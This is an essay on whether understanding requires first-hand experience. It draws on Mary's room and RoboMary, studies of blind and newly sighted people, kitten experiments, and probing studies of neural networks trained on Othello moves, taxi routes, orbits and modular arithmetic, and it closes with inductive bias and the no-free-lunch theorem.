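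The philosopher Earl Conee objected with the example of Martha, who is very good at visualising shades between those she has seen. She has never seen cherry red, but someone tells her that it is midway between burgundy and fire red. She is now able to imagine it, but until she does, she doesn't seem to know what it looks like. This is a problem for Lewis's account, but it also shows that Martha can find out what cherry red looks like without seeing it, as long as she has some experience of nearby shades.

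### Could someone install the result?

Mary has seen no nearby shades, so she can't do what Martha does. But Alter's *Phenomenal Knowledge Without Experience* describes cases in which people who have never seen any colour come to know what red is like. Lewis and others imagined surgeons who give such a person the brain structures that seeing red would have left behind. Lewis also allowed that the knowledge "could possibly be produced in you by magic". Jackson came to agree that seeing red is unnecessary, because a false memory trace would work just as well.

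The philosopher Daniel Dennett took this further in "What RoboMary Knows", where the learner does the work herself:

1. RoboMary is a robot who knows all the physical facts about colour vision. Her own colour system is locked, so the registers that hold the code for each pixel can take only shades of grey, whether she is seeing or imagining.
2. She looks at a ripe tomato, which appears grey to her, and notes the thousands of settings this produces in the rest of her machinery. These make up state A.
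3. She builds a model of herself with the colour system unlocked and works out what state the tomato would have produced. This is state B.
4. She notes every difference between the two and adjusts her own settings until she is in state B.

State B is the state that an experience of red would have caused, not the experience itself. Dennett concluded that RoboMary now knows what it is like for her to see a red tomato. According to *What RoboDennett still doesn't know* (2005), Dennett aimed to show that Mary could do the same if she fully understood the physical facts.

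Alter objects that RoboMary does not deduce what red is like from the physical facts. He compares two ways to learn that the angles of a trapezoid add up to 360 degrees. You could prove it from Euclid's axioms, or you could use a future neuroscientist's device that puts your brain into the state of someone who knows it, but works only if you first think about the axioms for a few seconds. You use the axioms both times, but you deduce the answer only when you prove it. Alter argues that RoboMary's method is more like the device. Dennett replies that this objection relies on an "improbable and extravagant distinction" between deduction and other ways in which a knowledgeable person can enlighten herself.

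The distinction seems sound to me, since someone who used the device would not have proved anything. But it matters for Jackson's argument against physicalism, not for whether knowledge requires first-hand experience. Alter and Dennett agree on that question, since both think RoboMary ends up knowing what red is like without ever having seen it.

Experience can still supply a true memory, though this point is trivial. If lightning put Mary's brain into the state that seeing a rose would have left, she might seem to remember a rose, but the memory would be false. More importantly, experience gives a person reason to trust the result. The lightning might have left Mary with the state that belongs to green, and she would have had no way to tell. But RoboMary also has reason to trust state B, because she calculated it. Seeing red is therefore not the only way to get the right state or to have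 good grounds for relying on it.

RoboMary can do this only because she has a complete science of her own machinery and can change any setting in it. Nobody has anything like this for a human brain, so people who want to know what red looks like have to look at something red. This supports the practical claim, at least for people. With neural networks, installing the result is routine. The robot with the copied weights could steer towards its red light the first time someone switched it on, without ever having seen red. (Whether it would have a conscious experience of red is another matter.)

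It is also not clear that Mary lacks understanding, if understanding means grasping how things depend on one another. She can explain why staring at a green patch produces a reddish after-image, which most people who have seen both colours cannot. Theories of colour vision even predict colours that no surface has, such as a yellow as dark as black, which a person may see as an after-image when certain cells tire. The philosopher Pete Mandik points out that someone who has seen all the ordinary colours but doesn't know the theory will be more surprised to see such a colour than someone who does know it. Mary lacks a conscious experience and the abilities that usually come with it. Anyone who thinks this leaves her without full understanding of colour must make conscious experience a further requirement for understanding, as the mother in Stephen Turner's example did for love.

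Seeing colours isn't enough to learn everything about them either. The philosopher Martine Nida-Rümelin imagined Marianna, who leaves a black-and-white room for one with red chairs, blue tables and abstract paintings, but no view of the sky. She now knows what blue looks like but not that it is the colour of the sky. Somebody could tell her by pointing at a blue table and saying that the sky is that colour.

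### What testimony can replace

People who have been blind from birth are the closest real cases to Mary, although they know far less about optics than she does. The philosopher John Locke thought that no amount of explanation could make a blind person understand colour. He suggested that a blind man might learn to call marigolds yellow but think the word described their texture.

Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman found that a blind four-year-old called Kelli already knew that colour belongs to physical objects and that only the eyes can detect it. In a series of experiments, the cognitive neuroscientist Marina Bedny and her colleagues have studied what blind adults know and how they come to know it.

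Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, compared 20 people blind from birth with 20 sighted people, and used another 35 sighted people as a reference group for some tasks. Participants received the names of 30 animals on cards, in Braille or print, and sorted them into piles by shape, then by skin texture, then by colour. Thirty animals make

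30 × 29 / 2 = 435 pairs.

For each pair of animals, the researchers counted how many people in each group had put both in the same pile. They then correlated the blind group's counts with the sighted group's. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 would mean none.

| Sorting by | Agreement between the two groups | One sighted person with the sighted group | One blind person with the sighted group |
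|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Texture | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.12 |

(The last two columns are averages. The difference between them for shape could easily be due to chance, but those for texture and colour could not.)

Colour shows the largest gap, and it is the only one of the three that cannot be felt. But it is also the easiest to put into words. Kim and colleagues measured how consistently sighted people used the same few words to describe their piles, and colour scored 0.47, against 0.17 for texture and 0.11 for shape. If blind people learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have done best on colour.

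The researchers concluded that blind people mostly infer what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is and where it lives. Someone who knows that a robin is a bird can infer that it has feathers and wings. This kind of inference works badly for colour, because close relatives such as polar bears and grizzly bears can have different colours. When sorting animals by colour, sighted people put the polar bear, the sheep and the swan together as white. The blind group's piles showed no such clusters and partly followed the animals' evolutionary relationships, which the sighted group's piles did not.

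Blind participants also had less precise knowledge of size. When they put 13 animals in order from smallest to largest, they agreed with the reference group's ranking on about 50% of the distinctions, compared with 81% for sighted participants. The average order was nearly the same in both groups, but individual blind people drew fewer distinctions between neighbouring animals. Both groups knew that elephants and rhinos are larger than bears and cows, but *Haptic Compensation in Blind People’s Conceptual Representations* notes that only the sighted group judged bears to be larger than cows. Some of this difference may come from familiarity rather than sight. The blind participants rated the animals as less familiar, at 2.6 on a four-point scale against 3.3 for the sighted participants, and anyone who has heard less about bears will know less about their size.

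The sighted group's answers are not necessarily the standard of understanding. *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* also compared blind and sighted people, and found that they differed most in judging how similar two birds are, such as a crow and a dove. But sighted people in industrial societies tend to judge this by appearance, whereas experts and people who live closer to nature rely more on behavior and habitat. A blind ornithologist might well understand crows better than a sighted person who sees them every day.

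Blind people can often infer something about a manufactured object's colour from its purpose. The National Eye Institute (2021) summarises a study in which people born blind, like sighted people, understood that two bananas are likely to be the same colour and why. Both groups also judged two stop signs more likely to match than two cars, because a stop sign's colour helps it do its job. Barratt reports in the British Psychological Society's *Research Digest* that blind participants could make such inferences about totally new objects, which they can't have done by remembering what someone had told them.

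*Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, 2025) tested this reasoning more directly. The researchers asked 19 people blind from birth and 59 sighted people to guess how many colours various objects have. The 60 objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual, where having many colours would help only one of the two do its job. Blind participants' guesses had an average correlation of 0.59 with those of the sighted reference group, compared with 0.72 for other sighted participants. A separate group had rated how useful it would be for each object to have many colours, and these ratings predicted the guesses of blind and sighted people about equally well (0.82 and 0.84). Asked about the fairy tale book, a sighted participant mentioned the ones at home, while a blind participant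 explained that such books are for children and that colours catch a child's attention.

Unlike the sighted participant's answer, the blind participant's gives a reason why the book is colourful. This is close to the kind of understanding Locke thought a blind person could never have. Many blind people do lack the sort of arbitrary fact that he thought they could easily learn by rote. Hauptman and colleagues cite a result in which all of the sighted participants but only half of the blind ones called bananas yellow and polar bears white.

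First-hand experience makes it hard to miss that polar bears are white, but a person can also learn this by being told. A blind person who doesn't know it has probably heard it too rarely, or had too little use for it, to remember it. Language models trained only on text readily give the usual colours of animals, including pink for axolotls, so such facts can clearly be learned from text.

Testimony even passes on some associations that nobody would think to teach. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) found in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* that people blind since early life also think of red as heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people do. Having this association may not amount to understanding anything about red, but the result makes it harder to say in advance what language can't convey.

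All these people had other senses, however. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, people expressed words through silent gestures. Blind participants produced relatively fewer gestures than sighted ones for animals and for objects too large or awkward to handle, but not for objects that people do handle, such as a banana. Blind people can peel a banana too, so their own experience may have supplied what sight would have. The experiments therefore show that testimony can replace a great deal of seeing for someone who can touch, hear and move, but not that it could replace every sense at once.

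### What takes some sensory contact

Turing cited the education of Helen Keller, the American writer who was deaf and blind, as evidence that a child machine could do without eyes or legs.

Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing to an illness at nineteen months. When Keller was six, her teacher, Anne Sullivan, arrived and began spelling words into her hand with a manual alphabet. Keller learned to copy the movements, but by her own account in *The Story of My Life* (1903) she did not realise that they were words. One day Sullivan held one of Keller's hands under the spout of a pump and spelled "water" into the other, and Keller understood that the movements were the name of what she was feeling. She later earned a degree from Radcliffe College.

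Keller's life shows that education can succeed without sight or hearing, but not that it can succeed without sensory contact. She could see and hear until she was more than a year and a half old, and she could still touch, smell and taste things afterwards. Before Sullivan came, she already had signs of her own. To ask for bread, she imitated cutting and buttering slices. She knew what bread and water were, and at the pump she learned to connect a word with something familiar. This fits Harnad's proposal that some words must be tied to the senses before definitions can build on them. It is less helpful to Turing, whose machine might have had only symbols.

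No human case can settle whether the symbols alone would be enough, because a person with no senses could not receive the symbols either. But people who gain a new sense can show whether knowledge from an old one carries over to it. In the seventeenth century, the Irish writer William Molyneux asked Locke about a man born blind who had learned to tell a cube from a sphere by touch. If the man became able to see, could he tell which was which just by looking? Both Molyneux and Locke thought he could not. The philosopher Gottfried Leibniz thought he could if someone told him that the objects were a cube and a sphere, since he would only have to reason that a cube has corners and a sphere has none.

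Richard Held and colleagues tested this in 2011 with five patients in India, aged 8 to 17, who had been born with treatable blindness. Within about two days of surgery, the patients handled or looked at an object similar to a toy building block, then had to pick it out from a pair. Guessing would have been right half the time.

| First object | Two choices | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Felt | Felt | 98% |
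| Seen | Seen | 92% |
| Felt | Seen | 58% |

The patients could tell the shapes apart by touch and by sight, but could hardly match a shape they had felt to one they saw. So the answer to Molyneux's question seemed to be no. The researchers later retested some of the patients, who had improved a great deal, in one case within five days. In the meantime they had received no training on the task, only everyday visual experience.

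The philosopher John Schwenkler argued that the first result might have come about because the patients couldn't yet see the blocks as solid objects. Two views of the same block can match in their outlines and patches of light, so a patient could score 92% by eye without seeing a solid shape. If the patients didn't yet see solid shapes, they had nothing to compare with the shapes they had felt. Their failure would then show that newly gained sight takes practice, not whether people have to learn to connect touch with sight. I think this is a serious objection to treating the experiment as an answer to Molyneux, but it matters less here. On either explanation, the patients needed some time with their new sense before they could use what they knew by touch to interpret what they saw.

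The experiment doesn't show that words could not have helped, because nobody gave the patients the sort of hint that Leibniz had in mind. Still, the patients improved strikingly fast, needing only a few days of seeing to connect years of touching with the new images. They didn't have to relearn what corners and edges are. If this carries over to machines, a system that has learned mostly from text might need only a modest amount of contact with the world to connect what it has learned with its sensor data. But it's far from certain that it does carry over, since the patients had learned about shapes by handling them, not by reading.

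### What takes action of one's own

Both the patients and the blind participants could move about and handle things. In 1963, almost fifty years before the study in India, Held and Alan Hein had tried to separate the effect of seeing from that of moving. They raised kittens in the dark and then put them, in pairs, into a drum with striped walls for three hours a day. One kitten walked around the drum in a harness. Bars and pulleys linked it to a small gondola carrying the other kitten, so that whenever the first turned or moved forward, the second did too. The two saw much the same things, but only the walking kitten saw the stripes move because of its own steps.

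After an average of about ten days of this, the walking kittens behaved normally. They stretched out their paws when lowered towards a table, blinked at objects coming at their faces, and kept away from the deep side of a visual cliff, a sheet of glass over a drop. The carried kittens did none of this reliably. Once they were free to run about in a lit room, they began to put out their paws normally within two days.

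It is tempting to conclude that an animal must act in order to learn to see. There are at least three reasons to be careful about this:

- The carried kitten was not simply passive. It could move its head and its legs inside the gondola, but moving its legs never took it anywhere, and the view often changed when it had done nothing. It may have learned that what it did and what it saw were unrelated, which was true in the gondola and a poor guide to life outside it.
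- It may have stopped paying attention. Richard Walk and colleagues argued this in 1988, after finding that kittens that were unable to walk about could still learn to judge depth if they had something interesting to watch.
- The tests all required the kittens to do something. A kitten might see the drop perfectly well and not know how to steer its feet away from it.

The third reason also suggests what the kittens learned by walking. To put out a paw at the right moment, a kitten has to know how far its leg reaches and how quickly a table seems to grow as the kitten approaches it. These facts concern the kitten's own body, so it would not learn them by watching another kitten, and nobody can explain them to it.

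Much other knowledge that comes from action can be learned from someone else's actions. A child who sees her brother press a switch and the light come on learns what the switch does, and she could have learned it from being told. Patel's seal hunters show how much people learn this way, although someone who had only watched the hunt would probably still throw the harpoon badly.

An engineer can give a robot even the facts about its own body. If the engineer measures the robot's arm and enters the length, the arm can reach accurately the first time it moves. If the arm later bends or someone fits a longer gripper, the stored length will be wrong. The robot then has to reach for something and see how far it misses, unless the engineer measures the arm again.

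## What have trained models learned about the world?

Researchers can train a neural network only on written records, which nobody could do with a person, and then examine the internal representations it has formed. In the simplest experiments, the records list moves in a game or turns in a taxi ride. The network might learn about the board or the streets, or only which moves or turns tend to follow others.

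### Reading a network's activity and changing it

When a network processes an input, each of its units becomes active to some degree, so the state of a layer is a list of numbers, x. A **probe** is a second, usually much smaller program that learns to predict some fact about the world from that list. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

score = w · x + b,

where w is a list of weights, w · x means multiplying the matching entries and adding the results, and b is a constant. A positive score means that the fact holds. Suppose a probe for "there is a black disc on this square" has w = (1, −1) and b = −1. If the network's activity is (3, 1), the score is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, so the probe reports a black disc.

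Probe results can be misleading in two ways. A powerful probe may compute the answer from other information in the network, so researchers also test it on an untrained network for comparison. The network may also contain the information without using it.

An **intervention** tests whether the network uses a state. The researcher changes the activity and lets the network continue. Subtracting w from the activity in the example gives (2, 2), which scores −1, so the network should now behave as if the square held no black disc. If its output changes in that way, the state was helping to produce the output. A world model has to pass both tests, since it must preserve the structure of something and the system must use it.

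### A board reconstructed from lists of moves

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) applied both methods to the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black and white discs on 64 squares. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc may change colour many times, so a list of moves does not directly show which colour is on each square.

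The researchers trained a network to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves, each written as a list of squares such as "E3, D3, C5". They didn't give it the rules, a picture of the board or even the information that E3 is next to D3. After training, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. They also picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained a network without any of the games that began with it. That network made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time, so it cannot have relied on memorised games.

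Linear probes got at least 20% of the squares wrong, not much better than on an untrained network. A probe with an extra layer got only 1.7% wrong at best, compared with about 25% on the untrained network. The researchers then changed the represented state of one square at a time and compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. Over 1,000 ordinary positions, the average number of errors fell from 2.68 without the intervention to 0.12 with it. Over another 1,000 positions that no legal game could reach, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The second result is especially hard to explain by memorization, since no game the network was trained on led to such a board.

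Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, explained why the simple probes had failed. Li and colleagues had looked for "black" and "white", but the network represents discs as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of whoever moves next, so a black disc changes label from one turn to the next. Once the labels matched, linear probes could read the board almost perfectly. A failed probe may therefore mean only that the researcher looked for the wrong feature. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, later trained seven language models on Othello and found that they all learned the layout of the board, with very similar internal features.

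What a network learns about Othello depends on the games it is trained on. Li and colleagues measured how much each square contributed to a network's prediction of the next move. In the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost always those that made the move legal. In a second network, trained on championship games, many distant squares mattered too, as they do to a strong player. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that an Othello network relied less on its internal representation of the board near the end of a game, when few moves remain and shortcuts may be enough.

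These experiments are good evidence that recorded experience can produce a world model. But Othello is an easy case, because a list of moves completely determines the position, whereas a written description of a kitchen leaves out most of what is in it. As Wu points out, the result also doesn't show whether the finished network could learn another game.

### From memorised sums to a rule

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a network that learned clock arithmetic, first by rote and then by a general method. On its 113-hour clock, 55 + 71 is 13, because 126 − 113 = 13. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums (113 × 113). It soon got all of those right but did badly on the rest. After around 10,000 passes through the training examples, it also got nearly all the other sums right.

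Nanda and colleagues worked out what it was doing:

1. It turns each number into a rotation. At frequency k, the number a becomes k × a/113 of a full turn.
2. It combines the rotations for a and b, using the standard formulas for the sine and cosine of a sum.
3. It gives each possible answer c the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which is 1 when c is correct.

A single frequency separates the answers poorly. For 55 + 71 with k = 1, the correct answer, 13, scores 1, but 12 scores 0.998. The network therefore uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, 13 scores 5 in total and 12 scores about −2.

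The researchers confirmed this by removing frequencies. The network did no better than chance without the five, but it did slightly better than before when they removed the other 95% instead.

The change was also less sudden than it looked. The network first memorised its examples, then gradually built the rotation method while still keeping the memorised answers. Its performance improved sharply only when a penalty on large weights removed those answers. Networks trained without the penalty never improved this way, so the examples alone were not enough to produce the rule. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, a 2025 follow-up, adds that earlier experiments had produced quite different mechanisms for the same sums just by changing the training settings.

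Learning arithmetic from examples is a clear case of learning a general procedure. It shows less about learning how the world works, because arithmetic has no facts that can be discovered only by observation.

### Manhattan from lists of turns

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained networks on taxi journeys in Manhattan, each written as a starting point, a destination and a list of turns. The best network chose legal turns 99% of the time. But the street map the researchers reconstructed from its routes looked very little like Manhattan, and its route planning broke down when they forced it to take detours. They concluded that its world model was incoherent.

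That conclusion now looks wrong for the best network. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked inside it and found an accurate map. For 99.6% of intersections, they could detect the taxi's presence from the network's activity at least 90% of the time. When they changed the represented position to an intersection one move from the destination, the network chose the right move from there in more than half of the trials for 94% of the intersections they could test. Another internal state represents the direction of the destination, and when the researchers fixed it at north, the taxi headed north.

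The illegal turns had a different cause. The network has to represent 4,516 intersections using lists of 1,600 numbers, so the representations overlap. Training included very few long journeys that were still far from their destination. On these journeys, the signal for the correct intersection can become so weak that the signal for a wrong one takes over. The network then makes a turn that would be legal somewhere else. When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the correct signal, the share of journeys without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

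The network is like someone who knows Manhattan's street plan but loses track of where they are. On the model-based account that Chen and colleagues describe, it understands a good deal about Manhattan, but on an ability-based account it would count as understanding less. A map drawn from its routes cannot show whether the network has the wrong street plan or the wrong position, because either error leads to impossible turns.

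The earlier verdict does seem right for networks that trained on efficient routes. Beckmann and colleagues compared two networks of the same size, one trained on random journeys and the other on approximately shortest routes:

| | Shortest routes, with noise | Random journeys |
|---|---|---|
| Intersections a probe could identify reliably | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Streets a probe could recover | 12.2% | 89.2% |
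| Intersections with exactly the right legal moves | 22.3% | 99.4% |
| Journeys completed despite forced detours | 0.2% | 63.1% |

The routes of efficient drivers seldom show what lies down other streets. Random routes are more like those of someone exploring. A network learned the map from a sufficiently varied record of journeys, without exploring for itself.

### Two ways to predict an orbit

Some of the same researchers later trained a network that predicted planets' orbits very accurately (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*). To find out what it had learned, they gave it a small amount of information about a new task, predicting the forces on a planet, and looked at how it filled in the rest. If the network had learned Newton's mechanics, those forces should have followed the law of gravitation, but they followed a nonsensical law instead.

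Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute much of the problem to how the network received its data. Each coordinate was given as one of 7,000 codes, and at the start the codes for neighbouring positions were no more alike than any other two. They used ordinary coordinates instead, and added a little noise to the past positions during training so that the network learned to tolerate its own small errors. They then varied how many past positions the network received and probed it for two sorts of quantity. A score of 1 means that the probe recovered the quantity perfectly.

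| Past positions visible | Shape of the ellipse | Force on the planet |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

With 100 positions, the network could do what the astronomer Johannes Kepler did, which was to find the ellipse that fits the path and continue it. Two points are too few to fix an ellipse in this way. But for short time steps, a planet's next position is roughly

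2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)².

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends its path towards the sun. A network that sees only two positions therefore has to compute something equivalent to the planet's acceleration, which is proportional to the force on it. The network learned to compute this Newtonian quantity because the researchers had ruled out the other method.

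Liu and colleagues think only the second network found the mechanism, and they suspect it would do better in unfamiliar conditions. They did not test this, and the ellipse-fitting network predicted more accurately over long stretches. They also probed the networks without intervening on them, so it is less certain than in the Othello case that the networks use what the probes detected.

The first network arguably understands something about orbits. Kepler understood something when he found the ellipses, and he found them in observations that Tycho Brahe had recorded. He lacked an account of why planets move in ellipses that would let him work out what would happen if the sun were twice as heavy. Newton supplied that account with no more contact with the planets than Kepler had.

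### Is a world model enough for understanding?

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, use findings of this sort to distinguish three kinds of understanding:

- **Conceptual understanding** requires a single internal feature that responds to the same thing under many descriptions. Researchers found one for the Golden Gate Bridge in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. It responded to the bridge in several languages and in photographs. When they fixed it at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge.
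- **State-of-the-world understanding** connects such features into facts, such as the fact that Michael Jordan played basketball. It can also follow changing facts, as the Othello network does.
- **Principled understanding** comes from finding a rule that ties many facts together, as the network did for clock arithmetic.

Beckmann and Queloz separate **crystallized** understanding, which formed during training and is now fixed, from **fluid** understanding, the ability to find a new principle while in use. The arithmetic network has only crystallized understanding, so showing it three examples of subtraction would not teach it to subtract. Researchers test for fluid understanding with puzzles that give a few examples of an unstated rule, which the solver must apply to the next case. Beckmann and Queloz thought language models were usually worse at this than people, but they were judging the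 models of 2025.

A model that has learned a rule may not always follow it. Beckmann and Queloz describe language models as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that run side by side. When Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, one mechanism estimates the answer at about 92, others work out the last digit, and together they give 95. But mechanisms can also conflict. For some logical arguments, researchers have found a mechanism that follows the argument's form correctly, but others that respond to whether its statements sound plausible can override it. So finding a correct mechanism inside a model doesn't show that the model's next answer will come from it.

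Most of the evidence Beckmann and Queloz cite concerns how a model works now. An engineer could have typed in the rotation method, just like the formula for falling objects, and it would have worked the same way, so their examples give little support to the constitutive claim. They give more support to the practical claim, since training produced a method that nobody had written and that researchers had to work hard to decipher.

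Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *Beyond World Models*, argue that a good world model isn't enough for understanding, though they don't deny that AI could understand. They define a world model as internal representations that track objects, their states and the rules by which those states change. Their first example is a computer that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter imagined building from dominoes that stand up again after they fall. Someone enters a number by lining up that many dominoes. The dominoes then fall along one path if the number is prime and along another if it has a divisor other than 1 and itself.

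Suppose someone enters 641 and asks why a certain domino on the divisor path never fell. The explanation we want is that 641 is prime, but a system that tracks every domino can instead answer that none of the domino's neighbours fell, that none of their neighbours fell, and so on.

The second example is mathematical proof. Euclid showed that there are infinitely many primes by supposing that you had a complete list, multiplying all the primes on it together and adding 1. Adding 1 ensures that dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1, so the result's prime factors must be missing from the list. A system could confirm that each line of the proof follows from the earlier ones without seeing why anyone would add 1. The mathematician Henri Poincaré thought most people would not say they understood a proof while its steps still seemed "engendered by caprice".

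The third is Niels Bohr's theory of the atom, in which electrons can occupy only certain orbits. Someone can picture electrons jumping between orbits without knowing that Bohr proposed this odd arrangement to explain why atoms give off light only at certain sharp frequencies. The philosopher Karl Popper held that such a person has not understood the theory as a solution to a problem.

One could reply that a world model can also represent primality, or the purpose of a step in a proof. Gupta and Pruthi answer that this makes the idea impossible to refute, because one could always add whatever was missing and call the result a world model. Their complaint is fair when applied to the general claim that understanding is having a world model, but not to a claim about a particular network, which can be tested and could easily turn out to be false. For example, someone could train a network on runs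 of the domino computer, probe it for a state that tracks whether the number is prime, switch that state, and see whether the predicted path changes.

The examples show that tracking the parts of a system can leave out the pattern that explains them. But contact with the world wouldn't obviously fill any of these gaps. Nobody sees that 641 is prime by watching more dominoes, and almost everyone who knows why Bohr proposed his theory learned the reason by reading or from someone else.

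### Words about sight, touch and movement

If text leaves something out, it is most likely what people know through their senses and bodies. In 2025 Qihui Xu and colleagues compared how people and language models rate about 4,400 words. Some scales had little to do with the senses, such as how pleasant a thing is. Others measured how much people experience it through sight, smell or touch, or how much it involves moving parts of the body such as the hand or foot. The models' ratings were closest to people's on the non-sensory scales, less close on the sensory ones and least close on those about movement. Models that had also learned from images were closer to people on scales related to vision.

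One would expect this pattern if people write more about what things are for than about how those things feel and how to handle them. As with the blind participants, though, disagreement is a poor measure of understanding. A model may misjudge how strongly people associate "hammer" with the arm and still explain correctly why a longer handle delivers a harder blow.

Training on images seems to have helped models mainly with what can be seen in images. Some of the improvement may have other causes, because models that accept images often also differ from text-only models in size and training. Images are recorded experience too, so the improvement is a reason to train models on more kinds of records, but it doesn't show that a model must encounter objects directly.

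### One child's recordings

Most models that learn from images are trained on far more of them than any child could see. In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues instead trained a neural network on 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months, roughly 1% of the child's waking life over that period. The network learned to match what the camera recorded with what people were saying at that moment. When tested on choosing the picture that matched a word such as "ball" from a set of four, it was right about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

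The network started with no special knowledge about how words work, but it could match some words with pictures of objects it had not seen before. This counts against the idea that a system must act to connect a word with how a thing looks. The network is a small, real version of the recording implant that Coelho Mollo and Millière imagined.

The network still depended on action, though, because it benefited from the child's first-hand experience. The child turned towards things, picked them up and held them close, and adults often named whatever the child was attending to. A camera fixed to the nursery wall would have recorded the same room but probably taught the network much less. Matching "ball" to a picture also falls far short of knowing that a ball will roll off a sloping table.

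### Does it matter who acts?

Testing whether a system's own actions make a difference requires giving two learners the same data and letting only one of them choose it. Held and Hein did this with kittens. In 2021 Georg Ostrovski, Pablo Samuel Castro and Will Dabney did the same with networks that learned to play video games. One network chose the moves. A second, passive network trained on the same images, moves and scores, in the same order, but had no influence on the game. The passive network usually played far worse.

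The passive network received all the data that the active network did, and unlike the carried kittens it could not have become bored. Its trouble came partly from gaps in the record. Each network estimates how good every available move is. If the active network overrates a move, it will try the move, get a poor score and lower its estimate. If the passive network overrates a move that the active network rarely makes, the record may never correct the error.

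This also helps explain the difference between the taxi networks. A network trained on random journeys learns where pointless turns lead, because those journeys contain many of them, whereas shortest routes contain hardly any. A record can substitute for first-hand experience when it happens to include the mistakes the learner will make.

People who compile a record cannot always predict the mistakes a learner will make. A learner that acts for itself makes those mistakes and sees what happens. This helps it get the right data, though a copy of its weights would play just as well.

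## How much must be built in before learning can start?

A learner that has no preference among the rules that fit its data cannot learn even from the right data. Suppose a learner has to work out which berries are edible. Each berry is red or not, round or not, and shiny or not, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, 110 means a berry that is red and round but not shiny. A rule marks each kind as edible or inedible, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules.

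The learner tries three berries. The red and round one (110) is edible, while one that is only red (100) and one that is only round (010) are not. Five kinds remain untried, so 2⁵ = 32 rules still fit. A berry that is red, round and shiny (111) is edible under 16 of these rules and inedible under the other 16, and every other untried kind splits them the same way. More tasting doesn't solve the problem. Even after the learner has tried seven kinds, two rules still fit, and the eighth kind is edible under one and inedible under the other. This learner can therefore only act as a look-up table of the berries it has tried.

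If the learner is limited to rules of the form "a berry is edible if it has all of these features", it has only eight rules to choose from, because each of the three features is either on the list or not. (With nothing on the list, every berry is edible.) Only "red and round" fits the three observations, so the learner can now predict that 111 is edible and that the other four untried kinds are not. It can classify all eight kinds after seeing three berries only because the limit excluded the other 248 rules from the start.

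Because of this limit, the learner cannot learn some rules, however many berries it tries. Suppose the edible berries are those that are red *or* round. The learner finds that 110, 100 and 010 are all edible. No feature is present in all three, so the only rule it has left is that every berry is edible. Then it tries a berry with none of the features (000), which is inedible, and no rule in its family fits all four berries.

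The computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in a 1980 report, *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*, that to go beyond its examples, a learner needs some other basis for preferring one generalisation to another. This basis is its **inductive bias**. In *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning*, Utgoff and Mitchell (1982) pointed out that a program with a fixed language for describing concepts may be unable to describe a new concept, and therefore unable to learn it. They proposed programs that extend their own language. But there are many ways to extend a language (such as adding "or", "unless" or "exactly two of"), so such a program needs a further bias to choose among them.

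A bias can favour some rules without excluding any. A learner could try "all of these features" rules first, and "any of these features" rules only if none of those fit. After the four berries in the last example, it would have two rules left, "red or round" and "red, round or shiny", and a berry that is only shiny would show which is right. Large neural networks are more like this learner. They can fit almost any pattern, and *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) argues that how they generalise depends less on the hard limits on what they can represent than on the softer preferences within those limits.

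### The no-free-lunch theorem

The mathematician David Wolpert (1996) proved in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* that no bias is best for everything if every possible rule is equally likely to be the true one. On that assumption, all learning algorithms have the same average accuracy on cases outside their training data. Whatever the berry learner predicts for the five untried kinds, it will get an average of 2.5 right across the 32 rules that fit. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives the expected error for k possible answers as (k − 1)/k, the same as for blind guessing.

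The result applies even to a precaution researchers often take when choosing between learning methods, which is to test each on data held back from training and keep the one that does better. If all rules were equally likely, keeping the one that does worse would work just as well.

How well a learner does in practice depends on how closely its bias matches the problems it meets, so some methods do better than others. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) explains that he assumes problems are spread evenly over all the possibilities as a mathematical tool, and does not recommend believing it. He adds that choosing a method requires knowing something about how real problems are spread, not just that they are spread unevenly.

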